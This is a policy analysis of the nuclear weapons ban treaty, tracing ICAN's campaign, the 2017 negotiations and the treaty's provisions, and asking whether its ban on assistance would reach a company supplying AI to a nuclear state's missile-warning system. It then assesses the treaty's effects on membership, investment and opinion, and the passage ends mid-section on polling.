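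Norway had also opened the cluster munition talks in Oslo, but this time it proposed no action. As a NATO member, it could hardly launch a campaign against the alliance's strategy, and a conference about facts could attract governments that would have avoided one about a treaty. A conservative government took office in Norway that autumn, and countries outside NATO took over leadership of the effort.

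Mexico held the second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states attending. In his closing summary, the chair said that the time had come for a diplomatic process towards a legally binding instrument. Several umbrella states objected, correctly, that the conference had not agreed to this. The summary was the chair's own, so he could state the majority's view without the minority's agreement.

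Austria used the same method in Vienna that December. The 158 states present now included the United States and Britain. Their attendance was a success for the organisers but made a strong joint conclusion impossible, so Austria instead issued a national pledge to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and invited others to sign up. The text, later renamed the Humanitarian Pledge, did not mention a ban treaty, so governments that still preferred a convention could also support it. In the end, 127 governments signed up.

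Supporters and opponents of a ban disagreed about whether the NPT left a gap to fill. Supporters compared nuclear weapons with chemical and biological weapons, mines and cluster munitions, which treaties already prohibited. The nuclear-weapon states and most of their allies answered that the NPT already dealt with the matter. Kmentt complains that they would not discuss the evidence itself and attacked the idea of a ban whenever someone raised the consequences of an explosion. If so, they made a tactical mistake, because most governments had not yet decided on a ban in 2013 and 2014, and the ban's opponents kept telling them that the conferences were about a ban.

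### Organisation and methods

By late 2017 ICAN was a coalition of 468 organisations in 101 countries, with an international steering group and a staff in Geneva. Doctors, church groups, lawyers and veterans of the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions worked in it, largely under their own names. ICAN itself submitted only two working papers to the 2017 negotiation, while its members and partners submitted about eighteen. Norway, a member of a nuclear alliance, provided some of ICAN's funding from 2010 to 2013 and asked it to help prepare the Oslo conference.

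ICAN's leaders had read the scholars who study how weapons become taboo, and according to an article in E-International Relations, they set out to cast nuclear weapons and their defenders as immoral. Fihn and two colleagues describe the daily work in *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons* (Just Security, 2017). They cold-called politicians, offered stories to journalists and held lunchtime panels at the UN. They also checked which countries were due to speak next and took ICAN's talking points to those delegations. These briefings probably mattered most to small countries, where one diplomat may cover disarmament, trade and fisheries in the same week and welcome well-informed help.

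The campaign also insisted that survivors speak. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima, addressed the negotiators in 2017, as did Sue Coleman, an Aboriginal woman who grew up near a British test site in South Australia. Including people harmed by nuclear tests helped the campaign because the survivors of the two bombings were old and nearly all Japanese or Korean, and their own governments were under American protection. The tests had also harmed people in Kazakhstan, Algeria and the Pacific islands, which gave more governments a grievance of their own. A campaign against AI in nuclear command would have no such witnesses and could point only to near misses, such as the false alarm that Petrov caught in 1983.

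It is hard to say how much of the success belongs to ICAN, because most of the detailed accounts come from people who took part. The title of the *Just Security* article credits the campaigners. *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons* (Kmentt, 2021) uses internal papers to trace the decisions of a small group of government officials. Governments made all the formal moves, since only they can introduce a resolution or call a UN vote. Austria and Mexico did much of the early work. Ireland and South Africa brought a different kind of authority, because Ireland had first proposed the idea that became the NPT and South Africa had built nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. Brazil and Nigeria helped show that the treaty was not a European project.

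Most of the eventual supporters had also renounced nuclear weapons long before ICAN existed. Some 115 countries belonged to nuclear-weapon-free zones, set up by regional treaties in Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific and parts of Asia. These governments already rejected the bomb, and ICAN and its allies convinced them that they could make international law on it without the nuclear-armed states.

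### From working group to mandate

The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing body for negotiating arms treaties, works by consensus and had produced no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. The ban's supporters moved the subject in stages to the General Assembly, which votes by majority.

| Date | Body | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | General Assembly | Set up a working group on disarmament talks | 147 | 4 | 31 |
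| December 2015 | General Assembly | Set up a second working group | 138 | 12 | 34 |
| August 2016 | Second working group | Recommend negotiations on a ban in 2017 | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| October 2016 | First Committee | Convene the negotiations | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| December 2016 | General Assembly | Convene the negotiations | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| July 2017 | Negotiating conference | Adopt the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

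Austria, Mexico and Norway proposed the first working group. According to UNIDIR (2013), the UN's disarmament research institute, only France, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, while China, India, Israel and Pakistan abstained. It met in Geneva in 2013 under a Costa Rican chair and could only collect proposals. The five nuclear-weapon states boycotted it, and Müller and Wunderlich think the boycott strengthened the supporters who wanted to go on without them.

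Until the NPT review conference of May 2015, many governments still hoped for progress through that treaty. The conference formally broke down when the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft outcome, ostensibly over a proposed zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Müller and Wunderlich also describe a hostile atmosphere, in which the nuclear-weapon states blocked disarmament measures they had accepted five years before, gave no reasons, and joined in an attack on the Swiss diplomat who was trying to write a balanced text. From then on, more supporters preferred to negotiate without the nuclear-weapon states. This also settled the argument against a convention, which would have needed those states' technical knowledge.

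Fihn says the ban comes from a judgment about unacceptable harm, not from frustration. But Tim Wright, ICAN's treaty coordinator, told Responsible Statecraft (2023) that he remembered "a strong sense of injustice". The sequence of events supports Wright's account, because the humanitarian findings had been available since 2013 but it took the failure of 2015 to turn a majority of governments towards a treaty.

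That autumn Mexico and its partners proposed the second working group. The five nuclear-weapon states wanted any such body to work by consensus, and the sponsors refused. This was perhaps the most important procedural choice of the campaign, because under consensus any of the five could have joined the group and stopped it from recommending a ban.

The group met in Geneva in 2016 without any nuclear-armed states, though umbrella states came and argued for smaller steps. Its options included a full convention, a framework agreement with later protocols, and a ban. Borrie and other researchers had warned in UNIDIR's *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* that states might not "agree on what exactly it is they are talking about". By the summer, a majority in the group supported negotiating a prohibition, according to Minor (2016), a researcher at Article 36. The chair, Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand,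 hoped to adopt the report without a vote, but Australia, an umbrella state, insisted on one and lost.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then led the resolution to start negotiations. Before the First Committee voted in October, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against the resolution rather than abstain, and to stay away from any talks that followed. In the paper, American officials warned that a ban could affect even states that never joined, by hindering nuclear planning, nuclear training and the transport of nuclear weapons within the alliance. Article 36 had hoped for nearly the same effects three years earlier. The officials had reason to exaggerate because they wanted votes, but the paper suggests that they did not think the treaty would be merely symbolic.

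Nearly every NATO member voted as Washington asked, though the Netherlands abstained. Among the nuclear-armed states, Russia, Israel, Britain, France and the United States voted no; China, India and Pakistan abstained; and North Korea voted yes. Over four years, opposition had grown from four votes to 38, while support had fallen from 147 to 123. States that relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection could accept a discussion of disarmament but not a ban on those weapons. By choosing a clear prohibition, the sponsors gave up those states' votes, which they did not need under majority rules.

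### Four weeks in New York

The conference opened on 27 March 2017 under Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador. Outside the hall, Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, protested with her British and French colleagues and told reporters that "we have to be realistic". George Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar, quotes the three governments' complaint that a ban "fails to take into account the requisite security considerations". None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and neither did Norway, which had paid for the campaign and hosted its first conference. Japan came on the first day to explain why it would not negotiate.

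Kmentt answers the complaint about security by saying that other states have security interests too. Fallout and famine from a nuclear war would reach countries that had no part in it, and some of those countries are in regions at least as dangerous as those of the umbrella states. This shows that the complaint was one-sided, but it gives a government that fears a nuclear-armed neighbour no reason to give up nuclear protection, and the treaty's drafters did not really have one to offer.

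Mukhatzhanova, who attended the talks as an adviser to the Chilean delegation, gives the best account of them in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2017). Participants from about 100 non-governmental organisations also attended. Under a compromise that Ireland and Iran had worked out, any participating state could object to an organisation without UN accreditation. The talks followed General Assembly rules, so a two-thirds majority could adopt the text.

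The negotiators had one week in March and three in June and July. No preparatory committee or group of experts had done any work for them. Egypt asked whether they had to finish that year, but Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa wanted a "lean" treaty that needed no second mandate. They feared they would lose the political opportunity, with a new American president reviewing nuclear policy and the next round of NPT meetings under way. Some experts called the result a "shotgun treaty", according to World Politics Review's *Why the New Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is So Polarizing*.

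Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela argued in March for adding a disarmament programme with deadlines, which would have brought back much of the old convention. They found little support. Whyte Gómez circulated a first draft on 22 May, a week after an NPT meeting in Vienna that she had skipped, apparently to keep the draft out of its debates. In June the delegations went through the text paragraph by paragraph, then split into four groups to settle the remaining issues.

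The hardest disputes were about how far to challenge the policies of the absent states:

- Mexico, Sweden and Switzerland saw no need to prohibit threats to use nuclear weapons, because the UN Charter already forbids threats of force. Others wanted the words because nuclear deterrence is itself a standing threat, and they won.
- Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and several Latin American states wanted to prohibit the transit of nuclear weapons. Austria and Mexico replied that nobody could verify it. A transit ban would have fallen mainly on the United States, whose nuclear submarines patrol the Atlantic and Pacific, and Whyte Gómez left it out.
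- Sweden, Switzerland and others asked for the strictest available inspections of civilian nuclear material. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had resisted that standard for years in the NPT and resisted it here. The conference only obliged members to keep whatever inspections they already had.

The United States and its allies gave up influence over the treaty's inspection rules when they boycotted the talks. Many of the governments that usually argue for strict inspections were absent, and Mukhatzhanova thinks nobody could have expected stronger rules without them. The United States and its allies later criticised the treaty for this weakness. Their absence made the treaty easier for them to dismiss, but it also made the text quicker to write. If they had attended, they could not have vetoed it, but they might have won over Sweden and Switzerland on several points and slowed the work past its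 deadline.

Political scientist Laura Considine criticizes the ban's supporters from the other side, arguing that they wanted to strip nuclear weapons of their legitimacy but were unwilling to challenge the institutions that confer it strongly enough. The negotiation supports her argument, at least on the NPT. Most, if not all, delegations called the NPT the cornerstone of the system and wanted the new treaty to build on it, even though it is unequal. But attacking the NPT would have lost the support of Ireland, Sweden and many others, and confirmed the main charge against the ban.

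On 3 July Whyte Gómez released a final draft, and two days later she resisted almost every request to change it. Several delegations asked what the meeting was for. The conference was evenly split that day on whether to delete the clause that lets members withdraw, and she kept it. Few delegations wanted to risk the whole text by reopening one article, so nearly all gave way.

The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, attended because its parliament had pressed the government to do so. It said from the start that it could not accept a text that conflicted with its duties to the alliance. On 7 July it asked for a vote and cast the only vote against the treaty. Singapore abstained, citing the lack of time and the rejection of its proposal on transit. Sweden and Switzerland were among the 122 states that voted in favour, despite doubts about the inspections and the treaty's relationship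 with the NPT. The United States, Britain and France declared the same day that they would never join.

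## What the treaty forbids and how far it reaches AI

The official text, the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, has twenty articles, and Article 1 contains all the prohibitions. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to:

- (a) develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices;
- (b) transfer them, or control over them, to anyone;
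- (c) accept them, or control over them, from anyone;
- (d) use them or threaten to use them;
- (e) "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits;
- (f) seek or accept help in doing it;
- (g) allow anyone to station, install or deploy them on its territory.

The nuclear ban treaty's clause on assistance goes well beyond what nearly all its members had already promised in the NPT. Stuart Casey-Maslen's *Interpreting the Ban on Assisting and Encouraging* (2018) points out that the comparable promise in the NPT binds only the five nuclear-weapon states and covers only help to states without nuclear weapons. Under the ban treaty, every party must refuse such help to everyone, including the nuclear-armed states.

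### Terms the treaty leaves undefined

The treaty has no article defining its terms. A warhead may be easy to recognise without a definition, but it is only one part of a working weapon, and military AI is more likely to be in the other parts.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), a yearly audit that compares every state's conduct with the treaty, is the most detailed attempt to fill the gap. Casey-Maslen, who was ICAN's research and policy coordinator in 2018, edits it, and ICAN staff contribute. It is therefore an interpretation by the treaty's supporters, and it is not binding. The audit defines a nuclear weapon as an explosive device that works mainly by nuclear chain reactions, inside something that delivers it, such as a missile or bomb. It counts the missile, its propulsion and its launch equipment as key components, so a party may not make those either.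 Aircraft and submarines are not key components, except for parts designed specifically to launch nuclear weapons. Guidance equipment that would suit nuclear or conventional weapons counts only if intended for a nuclear one. "Development" includes research and the computer modelling of warheads.

On this reading the treaty forbids a party to use AI to design a warhead, or to write guidance software for a nuclear missile. Radars, satellites and the software that interprets their signals are not on the list of key components, so a state's early-warning system is not a nuclear weapon or part of one, even if the weapons depend on it.

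National law may define a nuclear weapon more narrowly. Ireland's *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act 2019*, which puts the treaty into Irish law, appears to exclude from its definition something "separable from, and not an indivisible part of" the weapon. The 1967 treaty that created Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone uses similar words to leave out delivery vehicles. If the Irish act does the same, its definition would leave out a detachable missile, which Norwegian People's Aid counts as a key component, along with the missile's guidance software.

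### Joining, disarming and leaving

Article 4 lets a nuclear-armed state join in two ways. It can destroy its weapons before joining and then have an international authority verify this, or it can join first and destroy them under supervision. A state that joins with its weapons must take them off operational status immediately. Within 60 days it must submit a plan to destroy them and to eliminate or irreversibly convert "all nuclear-weapons-related facilities". ICAN's *A ban on nuclear weapons* puts the deadline for destruction at up to ten years. A state that hosts an ally's weapons must have them removed promptly.

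Since members must take their nuclear weapons off operational status at once, none could lawfully let AI run a nuclear force on alert. The treaty would be harder to apply to the software, because it does not specify whether a command network is a "facility", and nobody can irreversibly convert a program if someone may have kept a copy.

The treaty's inspections would not help with that, because they track uranium and plutonium. Ordinary members must keep their existing inspections, and those without a comprehensive agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency must bring one into force within 18 months. A former nuclear-armed state must accept more extensive inspections that can give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material anywhere.

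Article 6 requires each party to care for people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear use or testing has harmed, and to take steps to clean up contaminated land. *Victim assistance and environmental remediation obligations*, a briefing note by the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls this the first multilateral treaty with such duties for weapons of mass destruction. The duty falls first on the country that suffered, which can seem unfair, but the countries responsible have not joined the treaty. Article 7 requires members to help if they can, and gives any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons a particular responsibility to do so. Evans (2022) finds significant ambiguity about which nuclear activities, beyond explosions, the clean-up duty covers.

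Members may not attach reservations. They can withdraw if they decide that "extraordinary events" have put their supreme interests at risk, but they must give twelve months' notice, twice as long as the Mine Ban Treaty requires. A state at war when the notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. If members disagree about what the treaty means, Article 11 requires them to consult each other, and a meeting of the parties can offer its good offices. The treaty creates no court of its own and sets no penalties for breaking it.

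### Members, non-members and the ban on assistance

A clause on AI would add little for the treaty's members. A nuclear weapon is illegal whether a person, a computer or nobody controls it, and a state without nuclear weapons has no nuclear command in which to install AI. Article 1 also forbids transferring control over a nuclear weapon "to any recipient whatsoever", which a lawyer might stretch to cover a machine. But only a member that still had weapons could break that rule, and the treaty requires such a member to have already taken them out of service.

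Neither the existing prohibitions nor an AI clause would bind a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. The ban on assistance matters more because it forbids members to help non-members do what the treaty prohibits, even though the non-members are free to do it. Norwegian People's Aid counts 38 states whose conduct in 2025 conflicted with this ban, more than with any other prohibition. None of the 38 is a party to the treaty, and they include all 33 umbrella states. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Nuclear Umbrella Arrangements and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* calls reliance on an ally's nuclear weapons "inherently inconsistent" with the treaty's purpose. Casey-Maslen notes the odd result that a nuclear-armed state could join and comply from the first day if it disarmed on schedule, while an umbrella state would be in breach as soon as it joined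 unless it renounced its ally's nuclear protection.

Treaty members may still belong to alliances with nuclear-armed states and train with their militaries, as long as the activity does not involve nuclear weapons. This condition is easy to apply to a squadron of conventional fighter jets but much harder to apply to software, because the same program may serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

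### An AI supplier to an early-warning system

Suppose a company in Dublin trains an AI model and sells it to the United States for its early-warning network. The model uses infrared satellite data to judge whether a heat source is a missile launch and to estimate where the missile is going. Ireland is one of only five European parties to the treaty, with Austria, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See, and several large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Casey-Maslen lists "relevant software" among the things that nuclear-armed states may need from other countries but does not discuss AI, so whether the treaty forbids the sale has to be worked out from comparable cases.

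Ireland cannot just reply that the company is private, because Article 5 obliges each party to prevent and suppress prohibited activities by anyone under its jurisdiction, and to impose criminal penalties. Norwegian People's Aid goes further and holds that if a company makes key components for nuclear weapons, its home state is responsible for assistance. It gives the example of Airbus, whose joint ventures build and maintain French nuclear missiles. Airbus's defence division has its headquarters in Germany and its parent company has its headquarters in the Netherlands, and Norwegian People's Aid considers the conduct of both countries incompatible with the treaty. Casey-Maslen writes that to assist "does not mean to 'permit'", but that remark concerns whether a member must obstruct nuclear cooperation among its allies, not whether it must police its own companies.

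Article 1 does not list early warning, so the treaty forbids the software only if it helps with an activity that is listed. The most obvious is the use of nuclear weapons, since the United States keeps the option of launching on warning. However, Norwegian People's Aid requires the assisted activity to be under way or close in time, and a nuclear launch is normally neither. Possession is also listed and goes on every day, so a lawyer making the case against the company would argue that reliable warning helps the United States keep a usable arsenal. Norwegian People's Aid already counts guarding the bases where American bombs are stored, and keeping aircraft ready to carry them, as help with possession. Warning software is less directly connected to the bombs than guarding a base, though it may matter more to whether the arsenal works.

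The company would have a respectable defence. ICRC's *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities under the Treaty* accepts research and other activity to protect people against nuclear attack, and that protection depends on detecting incoming missiles. A better model might also prevent a false alarm like the one in 1983, and the treaty's preamble lists accident and miscalculation among the risks that concern its members. The ICRC describes the treaty's purpose as ensuring that nuclear weapons are never used again and are completely eliminated. Fewer false alarms make use less likely but also make an arsenal easier to keep, and the treaty does not specify which effect should prevail.

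Pine Gap, a joint American and Australian base near Alice Springs, weakens this defence. Hood and Cormier's *Can Australia Join the Nuclear Ban Treaty without Undermining ANZUS?* (2020) describes a relay station there, which receives data from infrared satellites that detect missile launches. The same data shows which enemy silos have not yet fired and are therefore targets for American nuclear retaliation. According to *Dangerous liaisons*, an article on the Australian commentary site Pearls and Irritations, the data passes automatically through Pine Gap to a control station in Colorado. Hood and Cormier conclude that Australia would very probably have to give up its part in the base's nuclear work before it could join the treaty.

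That is close to the Dublin case, but the governments' involvement differs greatly. Australians work in every part of Pine Gap and help manage it, so their government can hardly claim ignorance. The Irish government would be connected to the software only indirectly and might never have heard of it.

#### Contribution and knowledge

The ICRC proposes two tests, which it derives partly from the general law on when one state is responsible for helping another to break international law. First, the help must contribute significantly to the prohibited activity, or be of a kind that normally would. It need not be essential or direct, but remote or minimal help does not count. Second, the state must have acted in order to help, or have known that its conduct would help in the ordinary course of events. If both tests are met, the state is in breach even if the activity it assisted never takes place.

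The Dublin model would pass the test of contribution if operators relied on it to tell a launch from a forest fire, but probably not if it were one of a dozen programs that double-checked an older system. Outsiders could rarely find out how the model was used, because the buyer would keep the design of its warning network secret.

Governments have disagreed about how much a state must know or intend for its help to count as prohibited assistance. During the negotiations, Sweden proposed adding "intentionally" before "assist". The other delegations did not accept this, which suggests that knowledge is enough. Austria spoke of knowledge at the time, but after the treaty's adoption it told the ICRC that the clause referred to measures with the "object and purpose of actively supporting" prohibited activities. The difference matters for a company that sells software for profit and would just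 as readily sell it to a weather service, because the company knows what its customer does but does not aim to support nuclear weapons.

The ICRC considers it enough that a state was reasonably certain its conduct could contribute significantly. The stronger and more foreseeable the link, the harder it is to deny such knowledge. The ICRC gives the example of supplying enriched uranium to a country with an active weapons programme. A model that recognises hot objects in satellite images has many innocent uses, so nobody could infer from its sale alone that it would contribute significantly. An Irish official who had read the contract, or a newspaper report about it, would find it harder to deny knowledge when the licence came up for renewal.

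According to Norwegian People's Aid, buying ordinary shares in a missile maker does not break the treaty, but taking a controlling stake or making a loan earmarked for nuclear weapons does. A general software licence resembles the ordinary shares, while an AI model built to order for the warning network resembles the earmarked loan. The commentaries take a similar approach to military aircraft, so a member may usually service an ally's bombers that can carry nuclear or conventional bombs, unless the mission is clearly nuclear.

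Intelligence and planning leave less room for doubt. Casey-Maslen says that a member may not gather or share intelligence for aiming nuclear weapons, and that planning a detonation with a state about to carry one out would be a clear violation. Norwegian People's Aid treats routine nuclear planning inside an alliance as *encouraging* possession, because no strike is imminent. Applied to AI, these positions suggest the following results:

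| What the company supplies | Contribution | Knowledge | Prohibited assistance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite analysis showing which enemy silos are still loaded, for nuclear targeting | Direct help with targeting | Evident from the task | Yes |
| A model built to order for the missile-warning network | Significant if operators rely on it | Evident from the contract | Probably |
| Satellite data sold to many customers, including the same military | Depends on how the network uses it | Hard to prove | Doubtful |
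| A general-purpose model that anyone can download | Possibly large | None, unless someone reports the use | Probably not |

#### Who would decide

Members might well read the clause more narrowly. The Mine Ban Treaty uses identical words to forbid assistance, and Australia declared on joining that it understood them to mean "actual and direct physical participation". Hardly any software sale would count as assistance under that reading. Britain took the same words to cover training, joint planning and transport. The negotiators of the cluster munition convention dropped "in any way" because several NATO members wanted to remain free to plan jointly with the United States. The nuclear negotiators restored the phrase, which supports a broad reading, but each government still decides for itself how to apply it.

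Members have already faced a possible breach of the ban on assistance, by Kazakhstan. It is a party to the nuclear ban treaty and leases the Sary-Shagan range to Russia, which test-fired an intercontinental missile at the range in April 2024. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Is Kazakhstan assisting Russia’s nuclear-weapons programme?* argues that test-launching a missile meant for nuclear warheads is part of developing nuclear weapons, so a country that allows the test is assisting. The Monitor also records that Kazakhstan denies any breach. In March 2025 the other members confirmed Kazakhstan as co-chair of their working group on victims and the environment. No Russian test appears to have used the range that year, and Norwegian People's Aid returned to listing Kazakhstan as compliant. Since members did not punish Kazakhstan over an intercontinental missile test, they are unlikely to punish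 Ireland over a software licence. The clause would work mainly through company lawyers and export officials who preferred to avoid the question of whether they were assisting.

### What an AI amendment would require

Any party can propose an amendment under Article 10. The UN secretary-general circulates the text, and if a majority of the parties say within 90 days that they want to consider it, it goes to their next meeting or review conference. Adoption requires the votes of two thirds of all the parties, not just those present. The amendment enters into force 90 days after a majority of the parties have ratified it. With the 74 parties the treaty had at the end of 2025, 38 would have to support considering the proposal, 50 would have to vote to adopt it and 38 would have to ratify it.

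Amending the treaty would be slow. The parties meet every two years unless they agree otherwise, and the first review conference has just ended. Its declaration has a passage on AI but does not change the treaty's text. An amendment would have to go back to national parliaments for ratification. The original treaty needed 50 ratifications and took more than three years to get them.

Even then, the amendment would bind only the parties that ratified it. The others would stay under the original text, so two versions of the treaty would be in force for some years. For the parties that ratify it, the amendment could settle the supplier's case, for instance by forbidding them to let anyone on their territory provide AI for another country's nuclear command.

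The treaty's drafters would have to decide what a ban on AI in nuclear systems covers, with no agreed definition to copy. Su and colleagues suggest that future talks could set "clear red lines" for both the extent and the type of AI in "nuclear and related systems". A clause that named only launch decisions would not cover the Dublin company, while one that named all software connected with nuclear forces would include payroll programs and spare-parts databases.

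Article 8 also lets the parties consider "additional protocols", which it lists under measures for eliminating nuclear-weapon programmes. A protocol regulating AI in arsenals that their owners meant to keep would fit badly under that heading, although the article also uses the more general phrase "further measures for nuclear disarmament". The treaty does not specify whether a state could join a protocol without joining the treaty.

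A quicker option is for the parties to declare that the existing ban on assistance covers AI built for nuclear command. The ban has no list of forbidden goods, so they would not need to add AI to it. Several delegations used the same reasoning in 2017 to oppose separate bans on transit and financing. Austria argued that knowingly allowing transit was already assistance, and South Africa said the same of financing. When Cuba joined, it declared that it regarded both as prohibited. The ICRC agrees only where the conduct meets its tests of contribution and knowledge. The parties could make their declarations about AI one by one or together at a meeting, and no parliament would have to ratify them. A declaration would not bind a member that disagreed, but it would give the company in Dublin a warning before it signed the contract.

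## What the treaty has changed since 2017

The ban on assistance may make a company in a member state hesitate, but the campaigners hoped the treaty would stigmatise nuclear weapons even in countries that rejected it. Nine years after its adoption, some of that stigma should be visible in the treaty's membership, the financing of arms companies, public opinion, the policies of umbrella states or the arsenals themselves.

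### Membership

UN treaty records show that most members joined early. The table counts states from the date on which they deposited their ratification or accession.

| End of year | Parties | Joined that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 3 |
| 2018 | 19 | 16 |
| 2019 | 34 | 15 |
| 2020 | 51 | 17 |
| 2021 | 59 | 8 |
| 2022 | 68 | 9 |
| 2023 | 69 | 1 |
| 2024 | 73 | 4 |
| 2025 | 74 | 1 |
| 2026 (to 4 December) | 75 | 1 |

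Another 26 states have signed but not ratified, including Brazil, which helped lead the resolution that started the negotiations. Together with the parties, they make up 101 of the 197 states that could join, or just over half. Norwegian People's Aid finds that the treaty has grown at about the same pace as the NPT and the biological weapons ban did at the same age. It has grown more slowly than the Mine Ban Treaty, which the campaigners used as their model and which had about 150 parties after nine years.

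These numbers are weak evidence of stigma, because most of the members had nothing to give up. At the end of 2025, 60 of the 74 parties already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Norwegian People's Aid counts another 53 states outside the treaty that could join without changing any policy. The Marshall Islands, by contrast, has not joined and would have to change its policy to do so, although it suffered American nuclear tests and has long campaigned against testing. It leases the United States a range at Kwajalein Atoll, where unarmed American intercontinental missiles came down in February, May and November 2025, and joining would mean stopping those missile tests.

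The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution every year urging states to join the treaty. Christopher Watterson, writing for the Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian think tank, reports that 62 per cent of UN members voted for the resolution in December 2025. That is about 120 states, almost the same number as adopted the treaty in 2017. Norwegian People's Aid counts 140 supporters because it includes signatories and parties that missed the vote. It lists 44 states as opposed: the nine nuclear-armed states, 31 of the 33 umbrella states, and Argentina, Micronesia, Monaco and Ukraine.

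Some original supporters have changed sides. Sweden and Argentina voted to adopt the treaty in 2017 but now vote against the resolution. Switzerland also voted for adoption but has decided more than once not to join. The treaty has gained members in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, while its position has weakened in Europe, where most umbrella states are.

### The first review conference

The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, under the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, says almost 150 countries attended, including 75 parties, 26 signatories and 46 observers. The real number was probably lower. The report counts every party and signatory to the treaty, but only 55 parties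 attended the previous meeting, in March 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. The total may also count some signatories twice, because they attend as observers under the treaty's rules.

In *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, ICAN's executive director, Parke (2026), writes that more countries took part in the review than in any earlier meeting on the treaty. The first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, had 34 observers, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, and the March 2025 meeting had 31.

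The declaration rejects deterrence in stronger language than most diplomatic texts use, challenging "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in the Jiji Press report *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The declaration also calls for human control of nuclear weapons in the face of AI. The decisions included a work plan for recruiting more members. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, a Japanese campaigner's newsletter, Kawasaki (2026) reports progress on how to verify disarmament.

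The parties' most practical decision was to set up a programme, managed by the UN, to match communities harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 with governments, charities and others that offer help. Mian and Kütt (2025) point out in *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* that Britain and the United States set off 33 nuclear explosions on islands that now belong to Kiribati, and that no one has ever comprehensively studied the long-term effects on health there.

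But the programme depends on voluntary offers, and the parties postponed a trust fund that would have given it a steadier income. Before the conference, BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) called help for victims a key test of the treaty's progress and warned that too much attention to procedure could delay it. The British think tank asked the parties to explain how they would share the cost. They have still not done so for long-term funding, and the countries that carried out the tests are not members.

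Parke told reporters that the conference had nevertheless influenced Britain and France. In the preceding days, Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France had widened its law on compensation for test victims. Parke said both governments knew that the subject would be central in New York. The timing fits this claim, but France has had a compensation law since 2010, and British veterans had campaigned for decades. The conference may have affected the date of the announcements more than their content. Even if Parke is right, paying for past tests does not make either government less willing to keep its weapons.

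### Investment in nuclear weapons companies

The campaigners also hoped that a ban would drive investors away. ICAN and the Dutch peace organisation PAX track investment in nuclear weapons in a series of reports called *Don't Bank on the Bomb*. They identify the main companies that build the weapons, then search financial records for banks, insurers, pension funds and asset managers that lend to these companies or hold a significant share of their stock or bonds.

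The number of such institutions has fallen in every edition since the treaty entered into force, from 338 in 2021 to 306, then 287, then 260 in the edition of February 2025. This is the most favourable trend for the theory of stigma. The fall looks smaller over a longer period, since Article 36 cited a count of 298 in 2013, though the list of companies has changed since. The money made available to the companies has increased, from about $685 billion from the 338 institutions of 2021 to about $820 billion from the 287 in the edition published in early 2024. Rising share prices explain part of the increase, but a company does not suffer when some investors leave and the remaining ones supply more capital.

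The clearest case of divestment after the treaty is ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in Europe. In January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons within a year, citing changes in society and at the international level. The treaty plausibly contributed. However, the Norwegian government's even larger oil fund began excluding such companies in the mid-2000s, so a fund can reach the same decision without a treaty.

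Most of these companies depend far more on defence ministries than on any one investor. When an investor sells shares, someone else buys them, so the company loses money only if enough investors refuse to buy and its cost of capital rises. ICAN and PAX's list also covers only 24 companies, which work on the arsenals of the United States, Britain, France, India and China. Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea build their weapons with little help from investors a campaign could reach.

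In late December 2025, according to Norwegian People's Aid, the European Commission approved rules that let funds count investments in defence companies, including those that work on nuclear weapons, as meeting environmental, social and governance standards. The rules are part of a package meant to raise up to €800 billion for European defence. The Commission still treats antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons as prohibited under these standards. It chose these four because a majority of EU members belong to the treaties that ban them. Only three of the 27 members, Austria, Ireland and Malta, belong to the nuclear ban treaty.

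The Commission's list supports part of the campaigners' theory. A treaty ban can make a weapon unacceptable to investors, as it has for mines and cluster munitions, even in a year when several EU governments were leaving the mine treaty. But this effect depended on governments joining the treaties. Where most have refused to join, as with the nuclear weapons ban in Europe, the regulator has followed their position.

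### Public opinion

People in many umbrella states say they support the treaty. In a YouGov poll for ICAN in late 2020, at least three quarters of respondents in each of six NATO countries wanted their government to join. Such polls tend to exaggerate support, because few respondents have thought about the treaty and the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. An experiment can show how firm the support is by giving a random subset of respondents the arguments against the treaty before asking the same question.

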